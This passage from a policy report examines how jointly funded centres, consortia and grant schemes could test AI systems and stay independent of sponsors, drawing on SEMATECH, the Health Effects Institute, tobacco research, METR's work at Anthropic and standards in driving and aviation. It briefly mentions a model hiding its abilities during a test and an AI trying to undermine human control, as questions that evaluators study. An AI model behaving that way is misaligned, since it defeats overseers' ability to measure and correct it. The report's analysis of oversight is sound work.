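4. Recommendations on data standards and on making the British framework compatible with those of other countries.
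5. Recommendations on how the profession should grow.

Together these could help a hospital tell a competent assessor from a poor one, but they would not give the assessor a better test. techUK expects the work to lead eventually to professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors, so the consortium may certify people before the field's methods are settled. Other professions have also started this way, but the skills framework will need frequent revision.

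The work on access to information is the most useful to researchers. According to *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, a company may withhold data because the data are commercially sensitive or because it does not know what an auditor needs. Agreed rules might, for example, entitle an assessor to see records of past failures. A university team developing a new test could then ask for the same records on the same terms, instead of negotiating separately with every company.

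### Joint grants for alignment research

The AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, the closest British equivalent to a jointly funded research centre. The project gives grants to outside researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend and how to keep them under control. This work overlaps with assurance because researchers need ways to measure whether a technique has worked, but some projects will improve AI systems without producing better evidence about them.

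The UK's AI alignment project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its early backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, public bodies from Britain and Canada, and several philanthropic organisations. Anthropic and Amazon also provided computing power, and the launch plan included venture capital for companies that sell alignment products, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

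In February 2026 total funding rose by £12 million to £27 million. OpenAI, a new backer, provided £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. A project can receive up to £1 million, and the average grant was about £450,000.

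This arrangement avoids two of the problems that consortia had elsewhere. Governments and charities contribute, so the research does not depend on every company agreeing to pay. The grants go to outside researchers, so contributing companies do not have to lend their best engineers to a project their rivals will also see.

The institute leads the project, advised by a board that includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, also sits on the board of OpenAI, which became one of the largest known contributors about seven months after the launch. An adviser with inside knowledge of a frontier company can help the institute choose realistic projects, but the institute needs clear rules about which decisions that adviser may influence.

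Britain and Canada also plan to exchange information regularly about evaluation methods. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that the two countries would explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Public institutes can lend each other staff, as SEMATECH's members did, but they don't have to worry about losing customers.

### What the companies do by themselves

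The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support without government control. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says it identifies best practices, supports standards, promotes research, and helps companies share information with governments, universities and others.

One of the Forum's technical reports covers frontier capability assessments, which are procedures for finding out whether a model could increase serious risks, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The report describes emerging industry practices, and the Forum calls it a snapshot because the science is changing fast.

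The Forum's main advantage is that its members have the models and the people who test them. They can share findings on a new problem without waiting for a government to amend a contract. A description of what four companies do is useful to a smaller developer or a regulator that would otherwise have to guess.

But a report on common industry practice may not describe good practice. If all the members stop testing after a week because they want to release their models, the report might present a week as normal. Unlike SEMATECH's members, the Forum's members are testing products they sell, and nobody outside the industry can require them to study a question they would rather avoid.

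### Who does research and who holds meetings?

Several of these bodies have similar names but do very different work. Research bodies run experiments or pay others to run them, while convening bodies bring people together to share knowledge and agree on documents.

| Body | Who pays | Who decides | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Members, mostly in kind; NIST contributes staff | NIST | Convening and drafting |
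| CAISSI | US government, $10 million a year | US government, but companies can refuse access | Testing models |
| AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium | The British ministry supports it | BCS and the other core members | Convening and drafting |
| Centre for AI Measurement | British government, as part of its plans for the £11 million fund | NPL leads, with the AI Security Institute involved | Measurement research |
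| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and philanthropic organisations, £27 million so far | The AI Security Institute leads | Paying for outside research |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI companies | The Forum and its member companies | Convening and describing practice |

Convening organisations is useful when the knowledge already exists but is scattered among them. For example, the NIST consortium's documentation templates could save each member from designing its own. Convening helps much less when nobody knows the answer. Three hundred organisations can agree on how to ask whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, but answering that question still requires experiments.

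A research body also needs more money than a committee that writes templates. The committee can rely on volunteers and a small secretariat, while experiments on frontier models need specialist staff and a lot of computing power. Budget size is therefore a better indicator of what a research body can achieve than of what a committee can.

### How much do companies spend on joint work of other kinds?

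The companies have given much more to the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme to speed up science with AI, than to any project that tests AI. The Department of Energy leads the programme, and more than a dozen agencies take part. Washenko (2026) put its size at $5 billion in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*. It supported 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

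The department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to work with companies. In October, 11 companies pledged it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed.

The Genesis pledge is roughly 67 times as large as the Alignment Project's £27 million, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate Transformer used. OpenAI alone pledged about 27 times as much to Genesis as to the Alignment Project.

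The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because companies set the prices of their own credits, and a credit may cost much less to provide than its face value. But even at a tenth of face value, the Genesis pledge would be worth $240 million, more than six times the Alignment Project's funding. The comparison also leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety research, which may be far greater than anything they contribute jointly. That research can make a company's models safer, but outsiders can use or check only what the company publishes.

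Companies have an incentive to support Genesis because scientists who learn to use their tools with free credits may later pay for them, and discoveries made with their models are good publicity. They don't get these benefits from a new test that finds a dangerous flaw in one of their models.

The Department of Energy also gave companies an incentive to take part by requiring large teams to include a private partner when they applied for a share of $293 million in Genesis funding. It could use a similar condition to support assurance, for instance by reserving a small part of the donated computing for independent tests of the models the scientists are using. One per cent of the pledge would have a face value of $24 million, more than twice CAISSI's annual budget.

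## Can a centre be independent of the companies that help pay for it?

Companies that give a centre money, computing power or access to their models can influence its work without asking for anything in return. The Health Effects Institute, an American body that studies air pollution, seems to have kept this influence fairly small since 1980, although vehicle makers usually pay about half of its core costs. An AI centre could copy most of the institute's rules, but access would still be a problem. Scientists can measure air pollution without a carmaker's permission, but they usually need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

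### How capture happens without misconduct

The most obvious way companies can influence a centre is through the money they provide. In the illustrative centre, ten members each pay $5 million a year. The director is considering a study that would compare how well the members' networks read road signs in low winter sun, but thinks there is a 20% chance that a member with poor results will leave, an expected loss of $1 million. A study of better ways to label training images would cost the same and upset nobody. The director chooses the labelling study and can honestly defend the decision, because better labels are useful. If directors make the same calculation every year, the centre will never compare its members' products, even though nobody has forbidden it.

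Matching funds increase the pressure on a centre to avoid studies that might drive a member away. If the government adds a dollar for every dollar that members pay, losing a member that pays $5 million a year costs the centre $10 million a year, and the expected loss from a risky study doubles. A government that wants an independent centre would do better to pay a fixed amount.

Companies can also shape a centre's research questions by being helpful. A carmaker's engineers know which problems slow them down, such as false alarms that annoy drivers, and they describe them well at planning meetings. Pedestrians don't attend these meetings, so the agenda fills up with problems that are real but are the companies' own. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who studies bias in research, listed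 influence on the research agenda as one source of bias. SEMATECH's industry-led board did little harm in this way, because its members were buying the machines they tested.

A centre that will need access to a company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. Suppose it reports a serious fault, and the company then offers it three days with the next model instead of ten, saying the release schedule is tight. The centre can't tell whether this is the real reason, so it words its next report more gently.

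Career incentives can gradually weaken a centre's independence. A researcher who expects to apply for a job at an AI company in two years may favour that company without falsifying anything, by picking topics it admires and giving it the benefit of the doubt when a result is ambiguous. An engineer on loan from a member company has an even stronger reason to favour it, because it will decide on the engineer's next promotion.

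Publication rules can distort the record even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a centre completes 20 studies of its members' safety monitors, and half of the results are favourable. Members approve the favourable papers within days but raise detailed technical questions about the others. The researchers on four of these papers run out of time or change jobs before answering, so those papers are never published. Readers then see 10 favourable results out of 16, or 62.5%, instead of 50%.

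### What happened in drug and tobacco research

Medicine has the best evidence on how much sponsors affect a study's results, because companies and public bodies have both paid for many similar studies. Bero (2022), in *Overview of the Evidence on Sponsor Influence*, cites a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review covered papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Its main estimate, which combined 25 of these papers, was that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors found that the product worked, 63 or 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies would.

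Some of this gap may arise without bias, because a company may drop its weak drugs early and pay for large trials of only the promising ones. Careless methods don't explain the gap, since the industry-sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). But a sponsor can also get a good result through choices these checks don't cover, such as comparing its drug with a weak competitor. Somebody therefore has to review which studies an assurance centre chose and which it turned down, as well as the methods of each study.

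Sponsors have sometimes controlled publication much more bluntly. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist, told the workshop about a researcher who found that a generic thyroid drug was as good as the branded version. A journal pulled the paper at the last minute because the contract gave the sponsor final approval, according to the National Academies. The paper eventually came out, and the University of California now bans such contracts.

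The tobacco industry's research council failed much more completely. American cigarette makers set up a research committee in 1954, promised the public honest research on smoking and health, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. Outside scientists sat on its advisory board and approved grants to respected universities. Much of the money went to general research on cancer and other diseases, which was often good science but didn't test whether cigarettes caused them. Company lawyers bypassed the board and chose other projects for their usefulness in court. The companies pointed to all this research as a sign that it was still an open question whether smoking caused disease. The council closed after the companies' 1998 settlement with American states, and in 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had used it as part of a long-running fraud.

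The council's history includes plenty of deception, but its grants to universities would have been useful to the companies even if everyone involved in them had been honest.

### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got on badly, and each side produced research to defend its own position. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, explains that the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives then looked for a way to produce science that both could trust. They launched the Health Effects Institute in 1980. Greenbaum was its president when he gave this account, but its rules are easy to check. They work as follows:

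1. The EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on the board.
2. The board appoints a research committee and a review committee, and the sponsors have no say in these appointments.
3. Sponsors and others suggest priorities for a five-year plan.
4. The research committee invites proposals, chooses among them and oversees the studies.
5. The review committee, which had no part in choosing the studies, examines the results and writes a commentary on each one.
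6. The institute publishes every result, favourable or not, together with the commentary.

A carmaker can therefore ask for research on diesel exhaust, but it can't choose the scientists or stop the report. Having two committees helps because people who selected a study have some reason to defend it. The institute also takes no positions on policy, because its board worries that people would otherwise read later results as support for whatever it had already said.

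The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* page lists 24 vehicle and engine companies. If they paid half of the core budget in equal shares, each would contribute about 2%, compared with 10% in the illustrative AI centre, so losing one would do less damage to the institute's budget. The institute also studies pollution that almost all of these companies produce. An unwelcome finding may lead to stricter rules for the whole industry, but it doesn't cause customers to switch from one member to another.

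The institute's best-known test came from two studies linking fine particles in the air to early death. One followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities, and the other more than 500,000 adults across the country. The EPA relied on both when it proposed tighter limits in the 1990s. Industry wanted to see the data, but the scientists had promised to keep the participants' health records confidential. The EPA, industry and Congress called for a reanalysis, and the institute gave a new team, under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, full access to the data.

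Krewski's team checked the data, repeated the original calculations and then tried many other statistical models. The six-city study had found 26% higher mortality in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and the team got 28%. For the national study, the figures were 17% and 18%. But the team also found that the link was weaker among better-educated people, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with early death as well. The team couldn't rule out every other explanation, because it used the same participants. Still, the reanalysis settled much of the argument over whether the original calculations were correct, without anyone having to publish private records. An AI centre could handle a company's confidential data in the same way.

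GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) reported that both the EPA and industry officials considered the institute's work credible and objective. But after six years the institute had completed only four of its 49 projects, although it expected to issue many more reports that year. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current policy, so as much as 56% may have been less relevant. GAO recommended more open dialogue with the EPA, but closer contact with a sponsor can weaken a centre's independence. The slow pace is a bigger worry for AI, because developers would release several generations of models during a six-year study.

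The Health Effects Institute still publishes results that its sponsors may dislike. *HEI Annual Report 2025* describes a study that found national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. Another found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute help pay for the programme behind that study, according to HEI Energy. However, the institute chose these examples for its own report, and nobody can list the studies its committees never considered. Its board is also open to criticism because the sponsors have to agree on the members. A well-qualified scientist who has strongly criticised either side may never get a seat, and people who live beside busy roads have no equivalent say.

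### Access on the company's terms

The government funds the UK AI Security Institute, but the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and point out that this work relies on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days, but even excellent relations with every company might not have prevented the interruption.

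Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

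Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. The evaluators reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to state its main conclusions.

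Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it. That matters because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, and METR said its own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. The published benchmark results give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method of analysis.

Voluntary access hasn't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR disagreed with the company again. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that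 Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic socially, and that the company can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the audit. METR's published criticisms suggest that it is more willing to disagree than Gyges allows. But Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees can check only a small part of what a frontier company does.

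Redaction harms research on methods more than it harms a single verdict. A reader who trusts METR can use its conclusion without seeing the evidence, but another laboratory can't repeat or improve a measurement it isn't allowed to see. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement, particularly when there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

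### Why not keep the companies out?

An assessor with no inside knowledge of a system also depends on the developer, because it has to accept the developer's explanation of the system. AI companies see new failures first because they have the newest models and the records of what went wrong in training. Without inside access, METR's estimate of the speed of Anthropic's research would have been much less accurate, even if METR had published everything it found.

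Outsiders working alone also tend to study problems that are easy to access. DARPA's researchers could prove results only for a much smaller network than the one their industrial partners supplied, and without those partners they might not have discovered how large the difference was. A company is also more likely to use a method its own engineers helped develop.

Some evidence can't safely be made public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that publishing some details could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so the company gives evaluators "employee-like access" and asks them to publish reasoned conclusions. This is a clear improvement if the alternative is that nobody outside the company sees the evidence.

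The argument is weaker for early research. Researchers can try out a new test on an open model without permission, and may need a closed model only for a final check. Public money can also pay for good work without industry. Quinn Grundy told the National Academies workshop about publicly funded trials of blood plasma as a COVID-19 treatment. The researchers published their results in major journals even though many trials found that plasma didn't work. But they relied on existing hospitals, blood services and research networks, and governments have built much less such infrastructure for frontier AI.

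### Which safeguards would work?

If companies pay levies into a common fund, none of them chooses or pays a particular researcher. But voluntary pools are fragile. According to the National Academies, two institutions where Bero worked tried to pool industry money, and the companies withdrew, presumably because they no longer got recognition or influence. A hospital kept its pool going but defeated the purpose by revealing the sponsor after each award and having the doctor write a thank-you note.

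Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund under an independent non-profit, with published criteria for who counts as an independent assessor. That would help with antitrust law as well as independence, but the companies could still leave. A compulsory levy would solve this, because no company could stop paying when it disliked a result. If the companies had a combined revenue of $100 billion, for example, a levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $50 million a year.

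**Neutral assignment.** AI companies currently assess their own models or choose an outside firm to do it. The September 2026 Federation of American Scientists proposal by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh would have a federal clearinghouse assign auditors to companies that opt in. The clearinghouse would also accredit the auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Participating companies would pay fees to support the auditors, including new firms.

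This goes further than financial auditing, on which the proposal partly draws. An independent board oversees the auditors of American public companies, but each company still picks its own auditor. If the clearinghouse picks, auditors can't win more work by being lenient. Pure random assignment might send a cybersecurity firm to judge a model's knowledge of biology, so a lottery among firms with the right skills and no ties to the company would be better. The lottery would help less if only two or three firms qualified, since they would soon audit the same companies again.

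The main weakness is that participation is voluntary, so the companies with the weakest systems can stay out unless the government or large customers refuse to buy models that the clearinghouse hasn't covered.

The simplest publication rule is that no sponsor may veto a result. Frontier AI research needs exceptions, because nobody should publish instructions for a biological weapon to show that a model can provide them. A contract could list the permitted reasons for a redaction, set a deadline, and let a third party with access to the full text settle disputes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that, in an earlier case, METR didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence, so someone would have to judge that. The centre could also announce each study when it begins, so that readers in the example of the 20 safety monitors would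 see that four papers had never appeared.

An outside board protects a centre only if all of the money and all of the results go through it. Respected scientists advised both the Health Effects Institute and the tobacco council. Committees that the sponsors don't appoint select and review all of the institute's studies, while tobacco lawyers could pay for projects without consulting the council's board. The institute also had a second large sponsor with very different interests.

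The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, treats work in the previous four years for a company with a stake in the result as a conflict of interest. It also counts shares, patents, consulting and grants to a person's department. A four-year limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because it would exclude almost everyone who has recently helped to train a leading model.

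The cancer agency lets an expert with a conflict of interest attend as an "invited specialist", who can answer questions but doesn't interpret the evidence on cancer or help to write the conclusions. Company engineers could do the same at an AI centre, explaining how a model works but leaving the verdict to the evaluators. The UK institute already pays less than the private sector, and some good candidates would refuse a post that limited their freedom to take a company job afterwards. A narrower rule could bar evaluators for a year from joining a company whose model they had judged.

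Disclosure is easier to arrange but much less effective. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, told the same workshop that readers often don't know how far to discount a disclosed interest, and that distracted readers may even take the disclosure as a sign of expertise. People can also get round disclosure, as the cancer agency has seen. One expert received a letter about speaking fees that offered to increase their travel expenses instead, so that there would be nothing to declare.

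A legal power of access is the only one of these safeguards that would stop a company from withdrawing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies whose models could pose systemic risks need to give outside evaluators free access. Signing the code is voluntary, however. The AI Act is stronger because it allows the European Commission to evaluate these models and fine a company that refuses access.

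A law can force a company to provide a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers volunteer their concerns about it. Such a law also gives the power to a regulator, not to a research centre. The regulator could, however, obtain the model and then let the centre's researchers study it under the regulator's confidentiality rules.

### When the government is the sponsor

Government funding can also put pressure on a centre. The EPA gave the Health Effects Institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Its grant for 2025 to 2030 is $15 million, 40% less before adjusting for inflation. HigherGov, a database of government contracts and grants, lists the new grant under goals that include "energy dominance" and bringing back car industry jobs. The institute's committees still choose the studies, and the listing doesn't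 show that the EPA has influenced any of them. But the institute will presumably want another grant in 2030, which could affect what it chooses to study.

A government can also stop using a centre's research without interfering with it. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the EPA decided to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. The institute can still show that cleaner air saves lives, but that finding will now carry less weight in the agency's decisions.

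In May 2026, environmental groups asked why the EPA had abruptly cancelled a contract for a scientific report on how pollution and other health threats add up over time. Earthjustice and NYU Law's *Environmental Groups Probe EPA's Abrupt Halt to Scientific Report on Cumulative Impacts* (2026) gives the critics' side, and the agency may have had reasons it hadn't made public. The Health Effects Institute's energy programme had published its own report on the subject in 2025. The programme gets money from the EPA, oil companies and private foundations, so losing any one sponsor would be less likely to stop such a report.

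The American centre that tests frontier models has only one sponsor and has stopped publishing its research. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect partisan influence over federal agencies to grow after recent Supreme Court decisions, which is partly why they want private auditors to do the testing. But a federal clearinghouse would decide which auditors to accredit, so an administration that wanted easier audits could put pressure on the clearinghouse. Congress could make this harder by fixing the clearinghouse's budget for several years and letting the administration appoint only a minority of its board.

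## How often does the research become a standard that people use?

A centre's independence and willingness to publish everything it learns don't guarantee that anyone will use its methods. Of the methods described so far, only SEMATECH's cost model clearly became a formal standard that buyers across an industry adopted. Most of the other work produced only a published document or software tools. Some research on automated driving, machine-learning safety cases and aviation has gone further.

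### From a working method to a real approval

A method usually goes through six stages, and different people have to act at each one:

1. Researchers have a working method that they have tried on a realistic system. A company usually has to supply the system.
2. The centre publishes a document that outsiders can follow. Whoever owns the method has to agree, and the researchers have to write instructions as well as papers.
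3. Somebody proposes the method to a standards body. At ISO, national standards bodies vote on whether to start the work, and several of them must promise to supply experts.
4. The standards body publishes a standard. Committee members have to agree on the text, and their employers usually pay for their time.
5. A regulator or buyer cites the method. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission checks whether a new standard reflects the law before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
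6. An authority or buyer relies on the method when it approves a real product. A company has to submit evidence produced with the method, and an assessor has to accept it.

The order isn't fixed. A regulator can recommend a university's guidance without waiting for a standard, for example.

The committee stage usually takes the longest. The European Commission puts the average time to develop a standard at six years. In October 2026 it proposed changes that it expects to cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). If a seven-year centre has a working method after three years and takes another year to publish it and find a committee, the standard would appear in year ten at the average pace, or year eight at the faster one. Both dates fall after the centre has closed.

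Somebody has to pay for the standards committee work after the centre closes, but it costs little compared with the research. If an engineer who costs $200,000 a year spends a fifth of their time on a committee for six years, that costs $240,000 plus travel. A centre could set that money aside in advance, but grants tend to end on a fixed date, and a university researcher usually gains more from another paper than from a standard.

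Projects also stall because companies and regulators wait for each other. Companies have little reason to adopt a method that no regulator recognises, and regulators are reluctant to recognise one that few companies have tried. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop on inspection robots with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the nuclear and civil aviation regulators. The lack of established standards and benchmarks came up as an obstacle to approval in the discussion of railway robots. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest reference assurance cases, which developers in several industries could use as templates. A centre could write these long before a standard is ready, and the engineers who used the Australian boat code found its worked examples the most useful part.

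### Automated driving in Germany and Japan

Germany and Japan each paid for joint research on how to test automated cars, and ideas from both countries went into ISO 34502, a standard that ISO published in November 2022.

Germany's PEGASUS project ran from 2016 to 2019, with the economics ministry sharing the cost with carmakers, suppliers and research institutes. The partners studied a car that drives itself on motorways, and they wanted to test it in specific situations instead of accumulating miles. An engineer first describes a situation in words, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. The engineer then gives each relevant quantity a range, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres, and picks exact values for each test. The partners also designed a database of such situations, to be collected from recorded traffic.

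Two projects continued this work. SET Level dealt with simulation and ended in 2022, while VVM dealt with city traffic and ended in 2023.

Japan's economy ministry started the SAKURA project in 2018, and the Japan Automobile Research Institute ran it with the country's carmakers. Engineers using the Japanese approach sort causes of danger by what they disturb. Low sun disturbs the car's perception, a car cutting in disturbs the traffic around it, and a gust of wind disturbs its motion. In any dangerous situation that people could reasonably have foreseen, the automated car has to avoid a crash if a competent and careful human driver could have prevented it.

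Answering the second question requires a model of the driver. UN Regulation No. 157, a 2020 regulation on automated lane keeping, includes such a model, which draws partly on Japanese research. Once a neighbouring car has visibly started to move over, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, at which point the car slows by about 7.6 metres per second every second.

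Suppose the other car is travelling 20 km/h slower, or about 5.6 metres per second. The gap shrinks by

5.6 × (0.4 + 0.75) ≈ 6.4 metres

before the driver brakes. It shrinks by another 2.9 metres while the braking force builds up and 0.7 metres at full braking, or about 10 metres altogether. If the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, the automated car should therefore avoid a collision. If it cuts in 7 metres ahead, the model driver would have crashed as well.

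Japan led the drafting of ISO 34502. The standard's classification of disturbances and its test of what is foreseeable and preventable came mainly from Japan. Its progression from a described situation to ranges of values and then to exact values matches the work of the German project PEGASUS. But the Japanese and German projects exchanged ideas, and experts from other countries also worked on the text, so it is hard to say how much of the standard is due to PEGASUS. SET Level and VVM ended too late to have influenced the standard much. It covers motorways and similar roads, so VVM's results on city traffic would have to go into another document.

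SAKURA's research took about four years to become a published standard, two years less than the European average. The ministry and the carmakers helped by continuing to support the work while the committee drafted the standard. The driver model got into a regulation even sooner, because the UN's drafters needed a way to decide which crashes were preventable and Japan already had one.

Germany's vehicle authority approved a Mercedes system under Regulation No. 157 in December 2021. That was before ISO 34502 existed, and the approval doesn't show how much weight the assessors gave the driver model. There is therefore evidence that SAKURA's framework as a whole led to a published standard, but not that people use it.

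### York's method for machine-learning safety cases

Regulators have recommended AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, although it isn't a formal standard. It came out of a £12 million programme that ran from 2018 to 2023, according to the university's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme*. The university funded the programme jointly with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that owns the ship-inspection company Lloyd's Register. The company sells assurance but has no stake in any particular AI product.

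The method's developers, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain it with a network that reads road signs. Engineers work through six steps:

1. They identify how the network could contribute to an accident, for example by missing a stop sign so that the car enters a junction at speed.
2. They turn this into requirements that they can measure on the network itself.
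3. They specify what the training and test images must contain and check that they do.
4. They train the network and justify their choices.
5. They test it on images it has not seen.
6. They install it in the car, test it again and plan how to monitor it.

Each step comes with an argument template. Engineers fill in the blanks with their own claims and evidence, and the completed templates form an assurance case for the network. If they find a problem at one step, they go back to an earlier one.

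In the example's fog test, the network must spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a highly competent human driver. Engineers add more and more artificial fog to the images until the network fails this requirement, which happens at a level of 0.5 in the illustration. If the car will never meet fog that thick in normal operation, they can argue that the network is robust enough. They also have to show that the artificial fog is sufficiently like real fog, and a template includes a prompt for this.

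The last step can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. A car's computer may need a smaller version of the network, which stores its numbers less precisely and may perform worse. The engineers therefore repeat the tests on the hardware that will go into the car.

In 2022, reviewers consulted manufacturers of machine-learning products for healthcare to learn how AMLAS compared with their existing practice and whether it had gaps. The reviewers found the method clearly useful but recommended additional guidance for healthcare. The English health service now provides this in NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, which manufacturers are supposed to read alongside the method. The review is good evidence that manufacturers could work with AMLAS, but it did not measure whether the method helped them find more faults.

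Other teams have applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues describe the braking study as independent. The sepsis team found the first two steps hardest because doctors, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. Craft Prospect, a space company, tried the method on a simulated wildfire-monitoring mission and later used it for other space technology, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*.

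Britain's military aviation regulator gave AMLAS more official standing by listing it in a notice among guidance that applicants can consider when they work out how to assure machine learning in an aircraft (MAA, 2025). Applicants don't have to use it, though, and following it doesn't guarantee approval. Paterson and colleagues say AMLAS has also supported guidance from Britain's defence laboratory and ISO's specification on AI in road vehicles.

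The closest example to a real approval is a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, which was in clinical use while trials continued. Its developers had applied AMLAS, but during use they discovered that the system could correctly detect cancer and still mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard they had not foreseen. They then reopened their original hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues do not report that a regulator relied on the AMLAS argument to approve the system.

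AMLAS probably spread partly because its funding did not stop abruptly. The programme became the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which the university and the foundation still run together. The programme had also paid for trials with potential users. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* reports 26 demonstration projects worth more than £5.5 million, in fields such as shipping, space and healthcare.

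The method was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning. Paterson and colleagues say it is not primarily concerned with large language models, so its success with regulators doesn't mean it is ready to use on frontier AI.

### Aviation's unfinished standard

Aircraft makers and authorities began with a standards committee instead of a research centre. SAE International, an American engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, created a joint committee on AI in 2019.

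The committee planned to publish a report within six months on the gaps in existing standards. It published that report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), in April 2021. It didn't publish its 25-page classification of AI technologies, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), until December 2024, and didn't intend the classification as safety guidance.

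The main document, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will explain how to develop and assure aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. In mid-2025 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a target date of December 2025. By August, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. If the committee meets that date, the standard will have taken about seven years.

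Engineers will have to wait longer for help applying it. The committee expects to publish a report on example uses, a volume of supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in June 2027. It had planned to publish the examples by mid-2026.

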